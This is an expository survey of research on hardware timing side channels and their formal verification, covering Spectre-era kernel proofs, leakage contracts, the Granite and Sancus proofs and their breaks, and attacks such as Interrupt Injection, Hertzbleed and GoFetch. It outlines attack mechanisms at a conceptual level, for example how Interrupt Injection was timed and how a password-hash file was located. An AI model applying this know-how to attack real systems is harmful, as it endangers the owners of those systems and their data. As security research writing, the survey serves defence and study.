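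Davoli, Avanzini and Rezk (2024), in *On Kernel’s Safety in the Spectre Era*, proved that this works against attackers who have neither side channels nor speculation. Let δ be the lowest probability, over all system calls and addresses, that an address outside the memory a call may use is empty. Then

probability of an unsafe access ≤ 1 − δ.

For example, suppose a kernel divides its memory into a million equal slots and places 1,001 objects in them at random, and each system call may use only one object. Of the other 999,999 slots, 1,000 hold objects the call should not touch, so an attack succeeds with a probability of at most about 0.1 per cent. The theorem also requires that the results of system calls reveal nothing about the layout.

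A system call can satisfy that requirement and still reveal the layout. Davoli and colleagues describe one that compares its argument with the address of a sensitive kernel function, runs a long loop if they match, and always returns 0. The call returns the same result for every layout, but an attacker can tell from the running time whether the guessed address was right.

Speculative execution lets an attacker guess addresses without crashing the kernel. If the kernel reads an empty address while running ahead, the processor discards the error along with the other speculative results. If the address holds data, the read adds a new line to the cache. The attacker can therefore test one address after another until one holds data, and the bound of 0.1 per cent is no longer useful for assessing the attack.

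Davoli and colleagues recover a guarantee by adding a condition, speculative layout noninterference, which requires that system calls reveal nothing about the layout through side channels, even during speculation. A kernel that meets this condition is safe even without a random layout. But the condition is too strict for practical use. Reading memory reveals the address through the cache, so the condition would exclude every system call that accesses memory.

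They therefore propose another method, which inserts instructions that stop speculation before unsafe reads. This makes a kernel that is safe in ordinary execution safe under speculation too. The proof requires the original kernel to be safe for some reason other than its random layout, so developers must still find or prevent the bugs. The model covers wrong guesses about whether to take a branch and reads that return old values, but not wrong guesses about where an indirect jump leads, which attackers have also exploited since 2018.

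### Checking the claims of a sandbox

Swivel, a compiler published in 2021, hardens WebAssembly programs against Spectre so that untrusted programs can share a process. Its developers claimed that a malicious program cannot read memory outside its sandbox, and that an attacker cannot "poison" another sandbox so that it leaks its secrets. In *A Turning Point for Verified Spectre Sandboxing*, Cauligi, Guarnieri and colleagues (2022) stated these claims as precise properties and tried to prove them.

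Their model does not describe how a real predictor works. It is an over-approximation that allows the predictor to choose any destination within stated limits. Cauligi and colleagues treat breaking out as a failure of noninterference, where the secret is everything outside the sandbox and the attacker sees every value the program loads. The results differed between Swivel's two versions:

| Version | Breaking out | Poisoning |
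|---|---|---|
| For existing processors | Secure, under an assumption about the predictor | No proof possible |
| For Intel processors with added control-flow protection | Secure | Secure only if the attacker sees nothing but the data cache |

The first version clears the predictor whenever a program enters the sandbox. The proof assumes that the processor will then guess only destinations that the same jump has legitimately used. Under that assumption, the program stays inside the sandbox, but the processor can still guess the wrong one of two legitimate destinations and run a read that the bounds check should have prevented. Swivel's developers had claimed only that an attacker could not force such a mistake. Cauligi and colleagues could not test that claim, because their model does not distinguish mistakes that an attacker causes from those that happen by chance.

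The second version gives each block of code a label and checks on arrival that the processor has reached the intended block. After a wrong guess, it clears the registers that point to the program's memory, so later reads fail. But if a secret is already in a register, the program can still branch on it, and an attacker who can observe which path it takes learns something about the secret.

The analysis was useful because it showed which claims follow from Swivel's design and which need further assumptions. It too considers only the processor's wrong guesses about where the program goes next, so it leaves out Spectre variant 4.

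### Attacks on the defences

The second main form of Spectre uses indirect branches, which jump to an address held in a register or in memory. The processor predicts the destination, and an attacker can train the predictor from a separate program. The victim then briefly runs code of its own that the attacker has chosen, with registers the attacker partly controls. Running the two programs in separate processes is not enough to prevent this, so processor makers and kernel developers have tried to clear the predictor or keep each program's predictions separate.

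Trujillo and Yan's *TONTOU* traces how attackers got past a series of these defences. Linux first replaced indirect jumps with return instructions, which use a separate predictor. The Retbleed attack then manipulated the predictions for returns. AMD responded by sending all returns through one protected place in the kernel, but the Inception attack defeated this defence. Meanwhile, newer processors separated the kernel's predictions from those of ordinary programs. Attackers could still influence the kernel by manipulating the record of recent branches that the predictor consults, so Intel added ways to clear or isolate that record.

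Two attacks in 2025 broke this separation. Training Solo made branches inside the kernel train one another, so the attacker did not need to carry predictions across the boundary. Some versions used small packet filters that ordinary users can ask the kernel to run. Branch Privilege Injection exploited a delay in Intel's hardware. The predictor receives a branch's outcome and its privilege level separately, according to the abstract reprinted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Compromising Spectre v2 HW Mitigations By Exploiting BPRC (ETH Zurich)*. If the two arrive in the wrong order, an ordinary program can train predictions for the kernel.

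Trujillo and Yan noticed that most of the defences rely on the unstated assumption that, after the kernel clears or isolates the predictor, nothing under an attacker's influence will change it before the next protected branch. In AMD's current defence, Safe-RET, only two instructions run in that interval, and it is easy to check that both are harmless. But an interrupt can arrive between almost any two instructions, and ordinary programs can set timers that cause interrupts.

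Their attack, Interrupt Injection, times an interrupt to land in the gap. The processor switches to the kernel's interrupt handler, where the attacker uses Inception to plant a false destination in the return predictor. When the kernel resumes, it executes the return and briefly jumps to code the attacker chose. The attacker also evicts the gap's two instructions from the cache to lengthen the gap. Even so, the chance of an interrupt hitting the gap with the registers suitably prepared was only about 2 per cent, so the researchers ran the attack on all eight cores at once.

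On an AMD Zen 2 machine with the latest defences, the researchers found the kernel's randomised addresses in all ten attempts, in a median of about nine minutes. Linux chooses among only 488 positions for the kernel's code, but an attacker without side channels would have to guess right the first time. The researchers then read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second with 91.97 per cent accuracy.

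The following table compares this with the other attacks, ignoring errors:

| Attack | Rate | Time to read a 32-byte key | Data read in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectre test program on a laptop, 2018 | 10 kilobytes per second | 3 milliseconds | 860 megabytes |
| JavaScript with a coarse clock, 2019 | 10 bytes per second | 3 seconds | 860 kilobytes |
| Interrupt Injection, 2026 | 5.47 bytes per second | 6 seconds | 470 kilobytes |
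| Cloudflare Workers, 2026 | 12 bits per second | 21 seconds | 130 kilobytes |
| Cloudflare Workers, 2021 | 120 bits per hour | 2 hours 8 minutes | 360 bytes |

Even the slowest rate is enough to steal a key if the attacker knows where it is, but finding it is harder. At 5.47 bytes per second, reading all 16 gigabytes of the test machine's memory would take more than 90 years. Trujillo and Yan therefore searched only for the file of password hashes, which begins with the word "root" and always starts at the beginning of a memory page. They also filled most of the memory with marked data that the search could skip. They found the file in five of ten attempts, and the average run took 18 minutes. An attacker who has the hash of the administrator's password can then try to guess the password offline.

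The Hacker News (2026) reported that AMD engineers wrote a fix for Linux, dated 2 June 2026. If an interrupt lands in the gap, the kernel now sets the registers as though Safe-RET had finished and does not execute the vulnerable return. On Intel processors, Trujillo and Yan caused wrong guesses in test code they had added to the kernel, but did not build a complete attack. Intel says in *TONTOU* (2026) that its existing guidance covers the behaviour and that it plans no further guidance. Trujillo and Yan object that this guidance does not mention interrupts, and that Linux's default defences on Intel do not stop the technique.

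## Timing enters the models while other effects stay outside, 2018 to 2026

Constant-time code depends on an assumption about what can affect a processor's timing, and Spectre showed that this assumption was false for fast processors. Since 2018, researchers have replaced it with precise statements of what a processor may reveal, which they can prove or test.

### Leakage contracts

A leakage contract states what each instruction may reveal. In Reineke's formulation it is a set of rules such as "a division reveals its divisor". To apply it, one runs a program in the ISA model and writes down what the rules reveal at each instruction. Let Contract(σ) be the resulting list for a run from state σ. Let Attacker(σ) be what an attacker observes of that run on the hardware, such as the cycles in which instructions complete. The contract is sound for the processor if, for all σ and σ′ in which the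 hardware's internal condition is the same,

Contract(σ) = Contract(σ′) implies Attacker(σ) = Attacker(σ′).

If a contract is sound, any two runs that look the same under it also look the same to the attacker. The contract can therefore list more leaks than the processor has, but it can't leave any out.

The toy processor that divides by 0 or 1 in one cycle, and by anything else in 32, satisfies the contract "a division reveals its divisor" because two runs with the same divisors always take the same time. It does not satisfy "a division reveals the number being divided". If one run divides 0 by 0 and another divides 0 by 42, both reveal 0 under that contract, but the first division takes one cycle and the second takes 32.

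The programmer then has to show only that the program keeps its secrets under the contract. With σ ≡ σ′ again meaning that two states differ at most in the secret, the argument has two steps:

1. The program's proof shows that σ ≡ σ′ implies Contract(σ) = Contract(σ′).
2. The processor's proof shows that Contract(σ) = Contract(σ′) implies Attacker(σ) = Attacker(σ′).

Together they give noninterference on the real processor without requiring the programmer to study its internals. The two-line division program now fails at the first step, because the secrets 0 and 42 produce different lists. The contract removes the false assurance but does not make the program safe. A program that divides a secret by 7 passes, since the divisor is 7 in every run.

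The contract could be more precise. The toy processor reveals only whether the divisor is 0 or 1, so a contract that allows only this leak is also sound. It accepts more programs, including one that divides only by secrets greater than 1, but it also restricts the hardware more. If the next version of the chip had a shortcut for dividing by 2, the chip would still satisfy the first contract but would violate the second.

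RISC-V's Zkt extension is one published promise of this kind. Arm and Intel also each list instructions whose timing does not depend on their data once a program turns on a special mode. Reineke considers it an open question how to express these promises as leakage contracts, because none of them rules out timing differences caused by speculation.

### Speculative constant-time

The traditional constant-time rule is itself a contract, which reveals branches, memory addresses and the operands of variable-time instructions. Processors that speculate violate it. Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues (2026), in *(Dis)Proving Spectre Security with Speculation-Passing Style*, give a short program that shows how:

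    a[5] = secret
    (compute something with a)
    for i = 0 to 9: a[i] = public
    v = a[5]
    write 0 to address v

The loop overwrites the secret before the program reads *a[5]* again, so v is public and the program is constant-time. But the processor may predict that the loop has finished and skip it. It then reads the secret into v and uses v as an address, which leaves a trace in the cache.

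Speculative constant-time extends the rule to wrong guesses. Let d be a list of guesses, one for each branch the processor reaches, and let Leak(σ, d) list every branch condition and memory address in the run, including those on wrong paths. A program is speculative constant-time if

for every d, and all σ and σ′: σ ≡ σ′ implies Leak(σ, d) = Leak(σ′, d).

The definition lets the attacker choose every guess, so the verifier does not have to model the predictor. This is an over-approximation, since real predictors give an attacker less control.

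Stopping speculation after every branch would satisfy the definition but slow the program badly. Arranz-Olmos and colleagues focus on a faster defence already used in some high-assurance cryptographic code. After the loop, the program checks whether i is 10. If it isn't, the processor must have left the loop on a wrong prediction, so the program sets a flag and uses arithmetic to replace v with 0. The defence relies on the processor predicting branch directions but not arithmetic results.

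Arranz-Olmos and colleagues developed a way to check such programs with existing tools by rewriting them so that the guesses become an ordinary input. Where the original loop tests whether i is less than 10, the rewritten loop records the result of that test as leaked and then follows the next guess in the list. They proved that the original program is speculative constant-time exactly when the rewritten one is constant-time in the ordinary sense. Existing tools then found the leak in the example, and a proof assistant confirmed that the protected version is secure. The main result covers wrong guesses about branches, and an extension covers Spectre variant 4.

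These are all proofs about programs, so they protect a secret on a real chip only if the definition covers every way the chip speculates, which someone has to establish separately.

### From a program to a circuit

Several teams have proved that small, open processors satisfy a leakage contract. Reineke lists DarkRISCV, Sodor-2, Ibex and a simple out-of-order processor. *Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) points out that such proofs have generally assumed that the processor computes correct results, and usually that no interrupts occur. It removes both assumptions.

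Lau and colleagues designed a processor core that runs a subset of RISC-V. It works on instructions in four stages and has branch prediction, interrupts and connections to outside devices. They described it at the register-transfer level, which specifies what every register in the circuit holds after each clock cycle and is the form from which engineers generate a physical chip. They then proved, in the Rocq proof assistant, that there is a function f such that, for every secret and every number of cycles n,

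what the attacker has seen after n cycles = f(n, public information).

The public information includes whatever the contract reveals. Because the secret does not appear on the right-hand side, changing it cannot change what the attacker sees. The theorem does not specify how long operations take, so a multiplier may finish early when one operand is zero, provided the contract reveals whether an operand is zero.

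Lau and colleagues proved that f exists by constructing it. They made a copy of the core, which they call a shadow, and gave it dummy values in place of secrets. Whenever the real core is about to do something that could affect timing, such as taking a branch, the shadow receives the information it needs from the contract's list of revealed facts. They proved that the shadow always keeps the same timing as the real core. If some overlooked part of the core let a secret affect the timing, their timing would differ and the proof would fail.

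On this basis, the Granite team claims to rule out "known and unknown timing side channels", and the claim is justified for the circuit they describe. The seL4 proofs left out caches because their model of the hardware had none. Granite's model is the circuit itself, so it already includes anything inside the core that could cause timing differences. Adding branch predictors to an earlier version of the core took the team less than a day and left the specification unchanged.

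Lau and colleagues also connected the hardware proof to software. They wrote a program that checks whether compiled RISC-V code is constant-time and proved that it accepts only constant-time code. It accepted an implementation of the cipher Salsa20 in under a second. The combined theorem is that Salsa20 running on this circuit does not leak its key through timing. The contract is not part of the theorem's statement, so a mistake in the contract could not make the theorem misleading.

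The team found a mistake of this kind in its first contract, which allowed timing to depend only on branch conditions, load and store addresses, and whether a multiplication involved a zero. The proof failed because a program can also set the address the processor jumps to when an interrupt arrives. If that address depends on a secret, so does the timing. An earlier project that verified constant-time software for RISC-V had also overlooked this.

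Lau and colleagues exclude power use, timing differences within a single clock cycle, and attacks that involve physical access. The theorem covers one core running one thread, with a program that cannot modify itself. It also rests on unproven assumptions, including that a 200-line program correctly translates the design into a standard hardware language. The most important assumption is that memory's response time depends on which addresses the core requests, not on the values stored there. The team confirmed that standard tools can turn the design into a circuit for a programmable chip, but has not tested it as part of a complete system.

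### Testing chips whose designs are secret

Intel, AMD, Arm and Apple do not publish their circuits, so outsiders cannot prove anything about them. According to Reineke, their processors are probably too complex for current proof methods even if researchers had the designs. Researchers can still run experiments to look for contract violations.

*Revizor* (Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues, 2021) did this with random programs. It generates a short program and many inputs, and uses an emulator to find pairs of inputs that look the same under the contract. It then runs the program on the real processor with both inputs and checks which parts of the cache each run touches. If the two runs touch different parts, the processor has revealed something that the contract does not allow. The method needs no knowledge of the processor's internals because it compares two hardware measurements with each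 other rather than with a prediction.

For example, suppose that a contract reveals only the addresses that a program reads in normal execution, and that Revizor generates this program:

    z = array1[x]
    if y < 10 then z = array2[y]

With x the same in both runs and y equal to 20 in one and 30 in the other, neither run should read *array2*, so they look the same under the contract. If the processor guesses wrongly at the branch, it reads *array2[20]* in one run and *array2[30]* in the other. This leak, known as Spectre, shows up as a difference in the cache. Under a looser contract, which also reveals addresses read after a wrong guess at a branch, the pair no longer counts as a violation. The researchers loosened the contract step by step to filter out the leaks they knew about, then looked at what was left.

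On Intel's Skylake processors, Revizor found the original form of Spectre within minutes. With known leaks filtered out, it found a new, minor variant in which the duration of slow instructions affects the cache. It also found that on Intel's Coffee Lake processors, a write changes the cache before the processor has committed to it, which some published defences against Spectre had assumed does not happen. A proof that such a defence works would have left out this effect, just as the proofs that Spectre undermined had left out the effects it exploited.

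A later version of Revizor tests the boundaries between virtual machines, the kernel and ordinary programs. Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2025), in *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*, ran it on three Intel and three AMD processors for 88 machine-days in total. It found every known type of leak that the set-up could detect, plus four new ones, with only two false alarms. One of the new leaks exposed one virtual machine's cached memory to another, and a second let ordinary programs see values that the kernel had recently stored.

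*TREVEX* (2026) describes a tool that needs no contract or emulator and looks for any data that passes unexpectedly between programs or privilege levels during speculation. In tests on 20 microarchitectures from Intel, AMD and the Chinese manufacturer Zhaoxin, the tool reliably found known vulnerabilities on the machines that had them. It also found a new vulnerability on AMD processors that lets an attacker recover data from the floating-point division unit. The researchers showed that even a malicious website could use it to read data belonging to other programs or the operating system. AMD (2026) lists affected Zen and Zen+ processors and recommends a setting that operating systems can use to prevent the leak. It rates the severity as low because the leak exposes only limited kinds of data and privileged code seldom uses floating-point numbers.

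TREVEX also found that an attacker could inject false floating-point values into speculative calculations on AMD chips. The researchers first reported this as a new vulnerability because the known version seemed to need unusually small numbers as inputs. AMD replied that its 2021 entry for the known version had not included that requirement and therefore already covered the finding.

A test that finds no violation proves little, because there are far too many possible programs to try and no way to measure how much of a closed chip's behaviour a test has exercised. If a certain kind of speculation never happens during the measurements, Revizor cannot detect what that speculation leaks.

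The same limit applies to contracts that a tool learns from tests. *Automated Template-free Synthesis of Instruction-Centric Leakage Contracts for Black-Box CPUs* (Moreno Sánchez, Patrignani and colleagues, 2026) presents MALCOS, which starts with an empty contract and adds a rule each time a tool such as Revizor finds a violation. Suppose a processor handles a register differently when the register holds 0. A pair of runs with the values 0 and 1 then shows a leak, while a pair with 1 and 2 does not. From these pairs, MALCOS infers the rule "reveal when a program writes 0 to a register", which is more precise than revealing every value.

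Earlier tools chose rules from a list written by a person. A tool whose list contained only "an operand is 0" could not have described the toy processor, which also has a shortcut for dividing by 1. On real x86 and Arm chips, MALCOS learned rules for well-known leaks, such as those through the data cache. Moreno Sánchez and colleagues call the resulting contracts "boundedly sound", meaning they cover every leak seen in testing, but a proof about a program requires a contract that covers every leak the processor has.

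### Multiplication

The cryptographic library HACL\* has machine-checked proofs that its code is constant-time, but they rely on the assumption that multiplying two integers always takes the same time. Lau and colleagues note that this is false on some Arm and older Intel-compatible processors. If a processor multiplies by zero faster, for example, the time it takes to multiply a secret by a known nonzero number reveals whether the secret is zero. OpenSSL also shipped code that its developers considered secure under a model that left out variable-time arithmetic.

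A contract can easily cover this with a rule that a multiplication reveals its operands. The library must then avoid multiplying secrets, or its users must choose a processor with guaranteed constant-time multiplication, such as one with RISC-V's Zkt extension. Because the assumption is explicit and hardware makers can guarantee it, this gap is much easier to close than an unnoticed one.

### Power use that changes the clock speed

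Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues discovered in *Hertzbleed* that frequency scaling leaks information, and this leak is harder to handle. Modern processors raise their clock frequency when they have power to spare and lower it when they reach a power or temperature limit. The power a calculation uses depends slightly on the data, including how many of its bits are 1 and how many change from one value to the next. The data therefore affects the frequency, which affects how long the program takes.

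Wang and colleagues ran the same shift instruction repeatedly on an Intel i7-9700, using numbers with 16, 32 or 48 bits set to 1. In each case the processor alternated between 4.3 and 4.4 GHz, but it spent more time at the lower frequency when more bits were set to 1. A calculation of 4.3 billion cycles takes one second at 4.3 GHz and about 0.977 seconds at 4.4 GHz. The number of cycles is the same, so the difference would not show up under a contract that counts cycles.

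Wang and colleagues used this against SIKE, then a candidate for encryption that quantum computers could not break. The attacker sends the server a specially prepared message. Depending on a single bit of the secret key, the server's calculation may produce a 0, and thousands of later operations then also work on 0s. These operations use less power, so the processor runs faster and the reply comes back sooner. By repeating this for each bit, they recovered the full key over a network from two constant-time implementations, taking 36 hours for Cloudflare's library and 89 hours for Microsoft's.

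Both companies now check for such messages before processing them, which slows that step by 5 per cent in Cloudflare's library and 11 per cent in Microsoft's. According to the researchers' website, *Hertzbleed Attack*, Intel says all its processors are affected, and neither Intel nor AMD planned to change its processors' internal software in response. Owners can usually prevent the leak by disabling the feature that raises the frequency, but this slows the processor considerably, and on some systems the frequency still varies with the data.

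Mathematicians have since broken SIKE with an unrelated attack, but in 2023 the researchers showed that the leak also affects constant-time implementations of ECDSA and Classic McEliece. This leak is harder to exploit than a cache leak because the processor's frequency responds to total power use over millions of cycles, so the attacker needs a way to make one secret bit affect a great many operations.

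Granite's theorem would remain true on a processor with frequency scaling, because it describes what happens in each cycle, not how long the cycle lasts. But an attacker with a clock can measure time in seconds, which the theorem does not cover. Granite explicitly excludes power use, and Hertzbleed shows that this can also exclude some remote timing attacks.

### Prefetchers that read the data

Ordinary prefetchers use the addresses a program has already accessed to predict what data it will need, and load that data into the cache early. Some recent processors from Apple, Intel and Arm also have a data memory-dependent prefetcher, which uses the values stored in memory. If a value looks like an address, the prefetcher loads whatever is at that address. This speeds up programs that follow chains of pointers.

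The prefetcher also breaks the reasoning behind constant-time code. Such code can compute with a secret as long as it never uses the secret as an address, but the prefetcher may use it as one even when the code doesn't. Sprengers, Bognar and colleagues (2026) explain how the GoFetch attack of 2024 used this to extract keys from constant-time cryptographic code on Apple processors. Apple's prefetcher checks each eight-byte value in a block of memory that enters the innermost cache, and treats the value as an address if its bits 32 to 55 match those of the block's own address.

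Suppose constant-time code uses a secret bit to select one of two numbers, and an attacker has arranged for only one of them to look like an address. If the code selects that number, the prefetcher loads the memory it seems to point to, and the attacker detects the load in the cache. The program never uses the number as an address, even speculatively, so it also satisfies the definition of speculative constant-time.

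One group had warned, from studying academic designs, that such prefetchers were dangerous, and in 2022 it showed that Apple's M1 contained one. A second group then added the prefetcher to a formal model, when the chips were already on sale, and found that constant-time cryptographic code leaks under it. GoFetch later extracted keys in practice.

Sprengers and colleagues sort the leaks by how the prefetcher comes to read the secret:

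| Source of the data | Example |
|---|---|
| The program loads it | Constant-time code loads part of a key |
| It is next to data that the program loads | A key shares a cache line with a public value |
| The processor loads it after a wrong guess | Speculation runs past the end of an array |
| A prefetcher has already loaded it | One prefetch brings in a block that contains another apparent address |

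They found that selectively disabling the prefetcher, the main efficient defence, blocks only some of these. In three of the four cases, the program never officially reads the secret, so a programmer cannot spot the danger by checking what it loads.

Their own design, SecDMP, requires software to mark secrets in memory, and stops the prefetcher from acting on marked data or learning from it. They proved that, in their formal model, adding this prefetcher to a processor creates no new leaks, though any existing leaks remain. Combined with ProSpeCT, a hardware defence against Spectre, SecDMP makes constant-time code secure again in the model. On a research RISC-V processor, it increased chip area by 0.5 per cent and slowed programs by 0.36 per cent on average and 3.3 per cent at most.

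The proof depends on software marking its secrets correctly. A secret mislabelled as public would get no protection. A checker missed one of the KyberSlash flaws because of this kind of mislabelling.

Adding a prefetcher of this kind to the core's memory system would also invalidate part of Granite's proof. The cache's contents would then depend on stored values, and so would memory's response time, which the proof assumes is independent of them.

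### Where a jump sits in memory

*On Abnormal Execution Timing of Conditional Jump Instructions* (Wilde, Briongos and colleagues, 2026) found that a conditional jump's execution time can depend on its position in the program. Intel processors normally combine a comparison or subtraction with the jump that follows it. If the pair crosses a boundary between 32-byte blocks of code, fetching it takes an extra cycle. A loop with 200 such jumps took 305 cycles in one position and 495 in another. Up to 15.6 per cent of these jumps in the programs they examined were likely to be slow.

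Some code branches on a secret but tries to hide the result by making both sides do the same amount of work. The two sides still take different times if a jump on one side crosses a boundary and its counterpart on the other doesn't. Wilde and colleagues used this effect to send data between two processes on different cores at up to 16.14 megabits per second. Placing the instructions so that they don't cross a boundary removes the effect, and it made cryptographic libraries about 2 per cent faster on average. Two of them, wolfSSL and Amazon's s2n-tls, have adopted the change.

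The constant-time rule already forbids branching on a secret, so code that follows it is safe from this effect. The rule treats every branch as leaked, whatever the reason it might affect timing, so it covers a mechanism that its designers did not have in mind. Balancing the two sides of a branch works only if the programmer knows everything that influences their timing, and that knowledge can go out of date. Wilde and colleagues attribute about 90 per cent of the slow jumps on Intel processors to an update that Intel issued for chips already in use.

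### Which leaks proofs have closed

The strongest results so far differ greatly between kinds of leak and kinds of processor:

| Effect | Strongest result | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Timing inside the core, counted in clock cycles | Proof about the circuit | Granite's core, DarkRISCV, Sodor-2, Ibex, a simple out-of-order core |
| Timing of interrupts | Proof about the circuit | Granite's core |
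| Power use | Proof that the core satisfies a contract for power | Ibex |
| Data-dependent prefetching | Proof about a formal model, tests of the hardware | A research RISC-V processor |
| Timing and speculation in commercial chips | Tests | Intel, AMD, Arm and Zhaoxin chips |
| Changes in clock frequency | Changes to software and settings | Intel and AMD chips |

Each attack from 1996 to 2018 gave programmers something else to avoid. On small, open cores, a proof that covers the whole circuit ends this process for that circuit's timing in clock cycles, because the proof also applies to mechanisms that nobody has named. The Ibex result suggests that proofs could do the same for power, although a person had to work out by hand how the circuit's states correspond to the contract's.

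Commercial processors show no such convergence. Proof methods do not yet scale to them, and manufacturers keep adding features, such as data-dependent prefetchers, that no existing contract covers. Testing has become much better at finding leaks. TREVEX found only one undisputed new attack in 20 microarchitectures, but without a measure of test coverage, it is unclear whether few leaks of that type remain or the tests missed others.

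Hertzbleed would remain an obstacle even if someone proved that a commercial processor satisfied a contract for timing in cycles. To cover it, a contract would have to describe how data affects power and how power affects clock speed. Wang and colleagues had to work out the effect of data on power by experiment, for one part of the processor, and found that even the position of a 1 within a number affects power.

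## Repeated breaks of a processor design proved secure, 2020 to 2024

Sancus is a processor design without caches or branch prediction, so it should be much easier to model than a commercial processor. It extends openMSP430, an open-source version of a 16-bit Texas Instruments microcontroller, and its circuit description is public. Each instruction takes a predictable number of clock cycles. In 2020 a team proved that an extended version, Sancus_V, was secure. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers including some of that team broke it three times.

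### Interrupting a protected program

Sancus can run a program in an enclave, a protected area of memory with a code section and a data section. Only the enclave's code can read or write its data, and other programs can enter that code only at its first instruction. The attacker is assumed to control everything else on the machine, including the operating system and a timer that counts cycles.

The original Sancus ignored interrupts while an enclave was running, so an enclave stuck in an endless loop could block the whole machine. Allowing interrupts opens a side channel, because the processor finishes its current instruction before it responds to an interrupt, and the delay reveals how long that instruction takes.

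*Provably Secure Isolation for Interruptible Enclaved Execution on Small Microprocessors* (Busi, Noorman and colleagues, 2020) describes an enclave that checks a password. If the password is right, the enclave spends 4 cycles storing a value. If it is wrong, the enclave spends 4 cycles on two 1-cycle instructions that do nothing and a 2-cycle jump. Both paths end with the same 1-cycle instruction, so timing the whole call doesn't reveal whether the password was right. But if an interrupt arrives in the first cycle after the paths split, the processor responds three cycles later if the password is right than if it is wrong.

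It is not enough to make every response equally slow. After the interrupt, the enclave needs 1 more cycle to finish if the password is right and 4 if it is wrong, and the attacker can time that too. The team's design therefore waits twice. The longest instruction should take 6 cycles, so the processor waits until 6 cycles have passed since the interrupt arrived before it starts the attacker's interrupt handler. When the handler ends, the processor waits again, for as long as the interrupted instruction had taken to finish:

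| Cycles | Right password | Wrong password |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the current instruction | 4 | 1 |
| First wait | 2 | 5 |
| Total before the handler starts | 6 | 6 |
| Second wait | 4 | 1 |
| Rest of the enclave's program | 1 | 4 |
| Total after the handler ends | 5 | 5 |

(The table leaves out the fixed time for switching to the handler and back.) An attacker might instead interrupt the enclave as often as possible and count its instructions. To prevent this, the processor also accepts interrupts during the second wait and pads them in the same way. On a programmable chip, the waiting logic added 11 registers to a design that already had 1,488.

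### What the 2020 theorem states

Let M and M′ be two enclaves, such as two copies of the password checker with different passwords. Let C be everything the attacker controls, which is the rest of the memory and a connected device, and let C[M] be the whole machine. Busi and colleagues described two versions of the processor, H without interrupts and L with them. Two enclaves are equivalent in H, written M ≃ᴴ M′, if

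for every C: C[M] halts in H if and only if C[M′] halts in H.

Halting is a sufficient test because an attacker who can see any difference between the enclaves can write a program that halts for one and loops forever for the other. Equivalence in L, written M ≃ᴸ M′, has the same definition with L in place of H. The theorem, a property called full abstraction, is that

for all M and M′: M ≃ᴴ M′ if and only if M ≃ᴸ M′.

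An attacker who can interrupt enclaves can tell apart exactly the same pairs as one who cannot. A programmer can therefore ignore interrupts when checking whether an enclave keeps its secrets. The theorem does not rule out leaks that exist without interrupts. If the programmer had not balanced the two paths of the password check, the call would take 18 cycles for a right password and 16 for a wrong one, and in both versions an attacker could use the timer to tell which it was.

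The hard part of the proof is showing that interrupts give the attacker nothing new. Busi and colleagues defined a trace of what an attacker can see, then gave a procedure that takes two enclaves with different traces and constructs an attacker who distinguishes them without interrupts. They wrote the proof by hand. Van Bulck (2024) estimates in *Beyond the Surface* that the definitions of the two versions take up about 35 pages.

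Work on the proof exposed flaws in simpler designs, such as saving an enclave's registers in the enclave's own memory during an interrupt. The enclave could read that memory, detect the change, and behave in a way it never would without interrupts. Sancus_V therefore saves the registers where no program can reach them.

Enclaves that read unprotected memory posed another problem. Suppose one enclave always returns 0, while another reads an unprotected address twice and returns the difference between the two values. Without interrupts both return 0, but an interrupt handler can change the value between the reads, so the second enclave returns something else. The design therefore forbids enclaves from accessing unprotected memory.

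### The attacks of 2022

In *Mind the Gap*, Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens (2022) attacked Sancus_V and a second verified design, VRASED. VRASED performs remote attestation, which lets a distant party check what software is in a device's memory. In *VRASED* (2019), Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues described the design as the first formally verified scheme of this kind that they knew of. They verified it by machine, using a tool that derived a model from the circuit's source code.

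Bognar and colleagues found many attacks on the two implementations, all of which violated properties that the designers had proved. They attribute the failures to mismatches between the implementations and their models, attacker capabilities that the models omitted, and deductive errors.

In an implementation-model mismatch, the circuit does something that the model rules out. Busi, Focardi and Luccio (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, list seven that the 2022 study found in Sancus_V:

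| In the model | In the circuit |
|---|---|
| No instruction takes more than 6 cycles | One takes 7 |
| Instructions take their usual time after an interrupt | The first takes one cycle more |
| An enclave resumes once after an interrupt | It can resume several times |
| The interrupt handler cannot restart the enclave | It can |
| There is only one enclave | There can be several |
| Enclaves cannot access unprotected memory | They can |
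| Enclaves cannot change how interrupts behave | They can |

A small mismatch can defeat the design. If an interrupt arrives in the first cycle of the 7-cycle instruction, for example, the first wait would have to last minus one cycle for the handler to start on time.

These are mostly implementation errors, and Bognar and colleagues published patches for them. They warned that the patches did not address the causes of the mismatches and could not rule out more of them.

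Missing attacker capabilities are things a real attacker can do but the attacker in the model cannot. The study's example is a side channel through a device's direct memory access. The device in the Sancus_V model can only exchange data with the processor, keep time and raise interrupts. ORSHIN's *Attack Defense Framework* explains that a device and a processor may compete for the memory bus when they use memory at the same time, and the attacker can then detect when the victim accesses memory.

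Suppose a secret determines whether an enclave spends 4 cycles writing to its data section or runs four 1-cycle instructions that do nothing. Both paths take the same time, and the device cannot read the data. But if the device keeps requesting access to the same memory, one of its requests may have to wait when the enclave writes, and none will wait when it does not. This delay, which the model left out, can reveal the secret. The processor's two waits do not prevent the attack, because it needs no interrupt. ORSHIN recommends constant-time code as a defence.

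Busi and colleagues had themselves stated that the model covers only one enclave and leaves out cryptography. In *Wait a Cycle*, Van Dijck, Bognar and Van Bulck (2025) found a timing flaw in the circuit that Sancus uses to compare authentication tags. The model also depends on predictable instruction times, which even small processors do not always have. In *Intellectual Property Exposure*, Bognar, Magnus and colleagues (2024) measured leaks through cache timing and interrupt delays on commercial chips of the same MSP430 family.

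Deductive errors are mistakes in the reasoning from the model to the claimed property. The ones found in 2022 must have concerned VRASED, because nobody had yet found a flaw in the reasoning of the Sancus_V proof. At least three later designs, RATA, APEX and PURE, had based their security arguments on VRASED's, so the attacks may affect them too. Van Bulck counts more than 16 mismatches or omissions across Sancus_V and VRASED.

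### Learning a model from the circuit

Busi, Focardi and Luccio built ALVIE, a tool that automates the search for mismatches, which Bognar and colleagues had done by hand. The user lists the actions available to the attacker and the enclave, and what the attacker can observe. ALVIE turns sequences of these actions into programs and runs them on a simulator generated from the Sancus circuit description. From the results it infers a finite automaton, a set of states with a rule that gives the next state and the observation for each action in each state.

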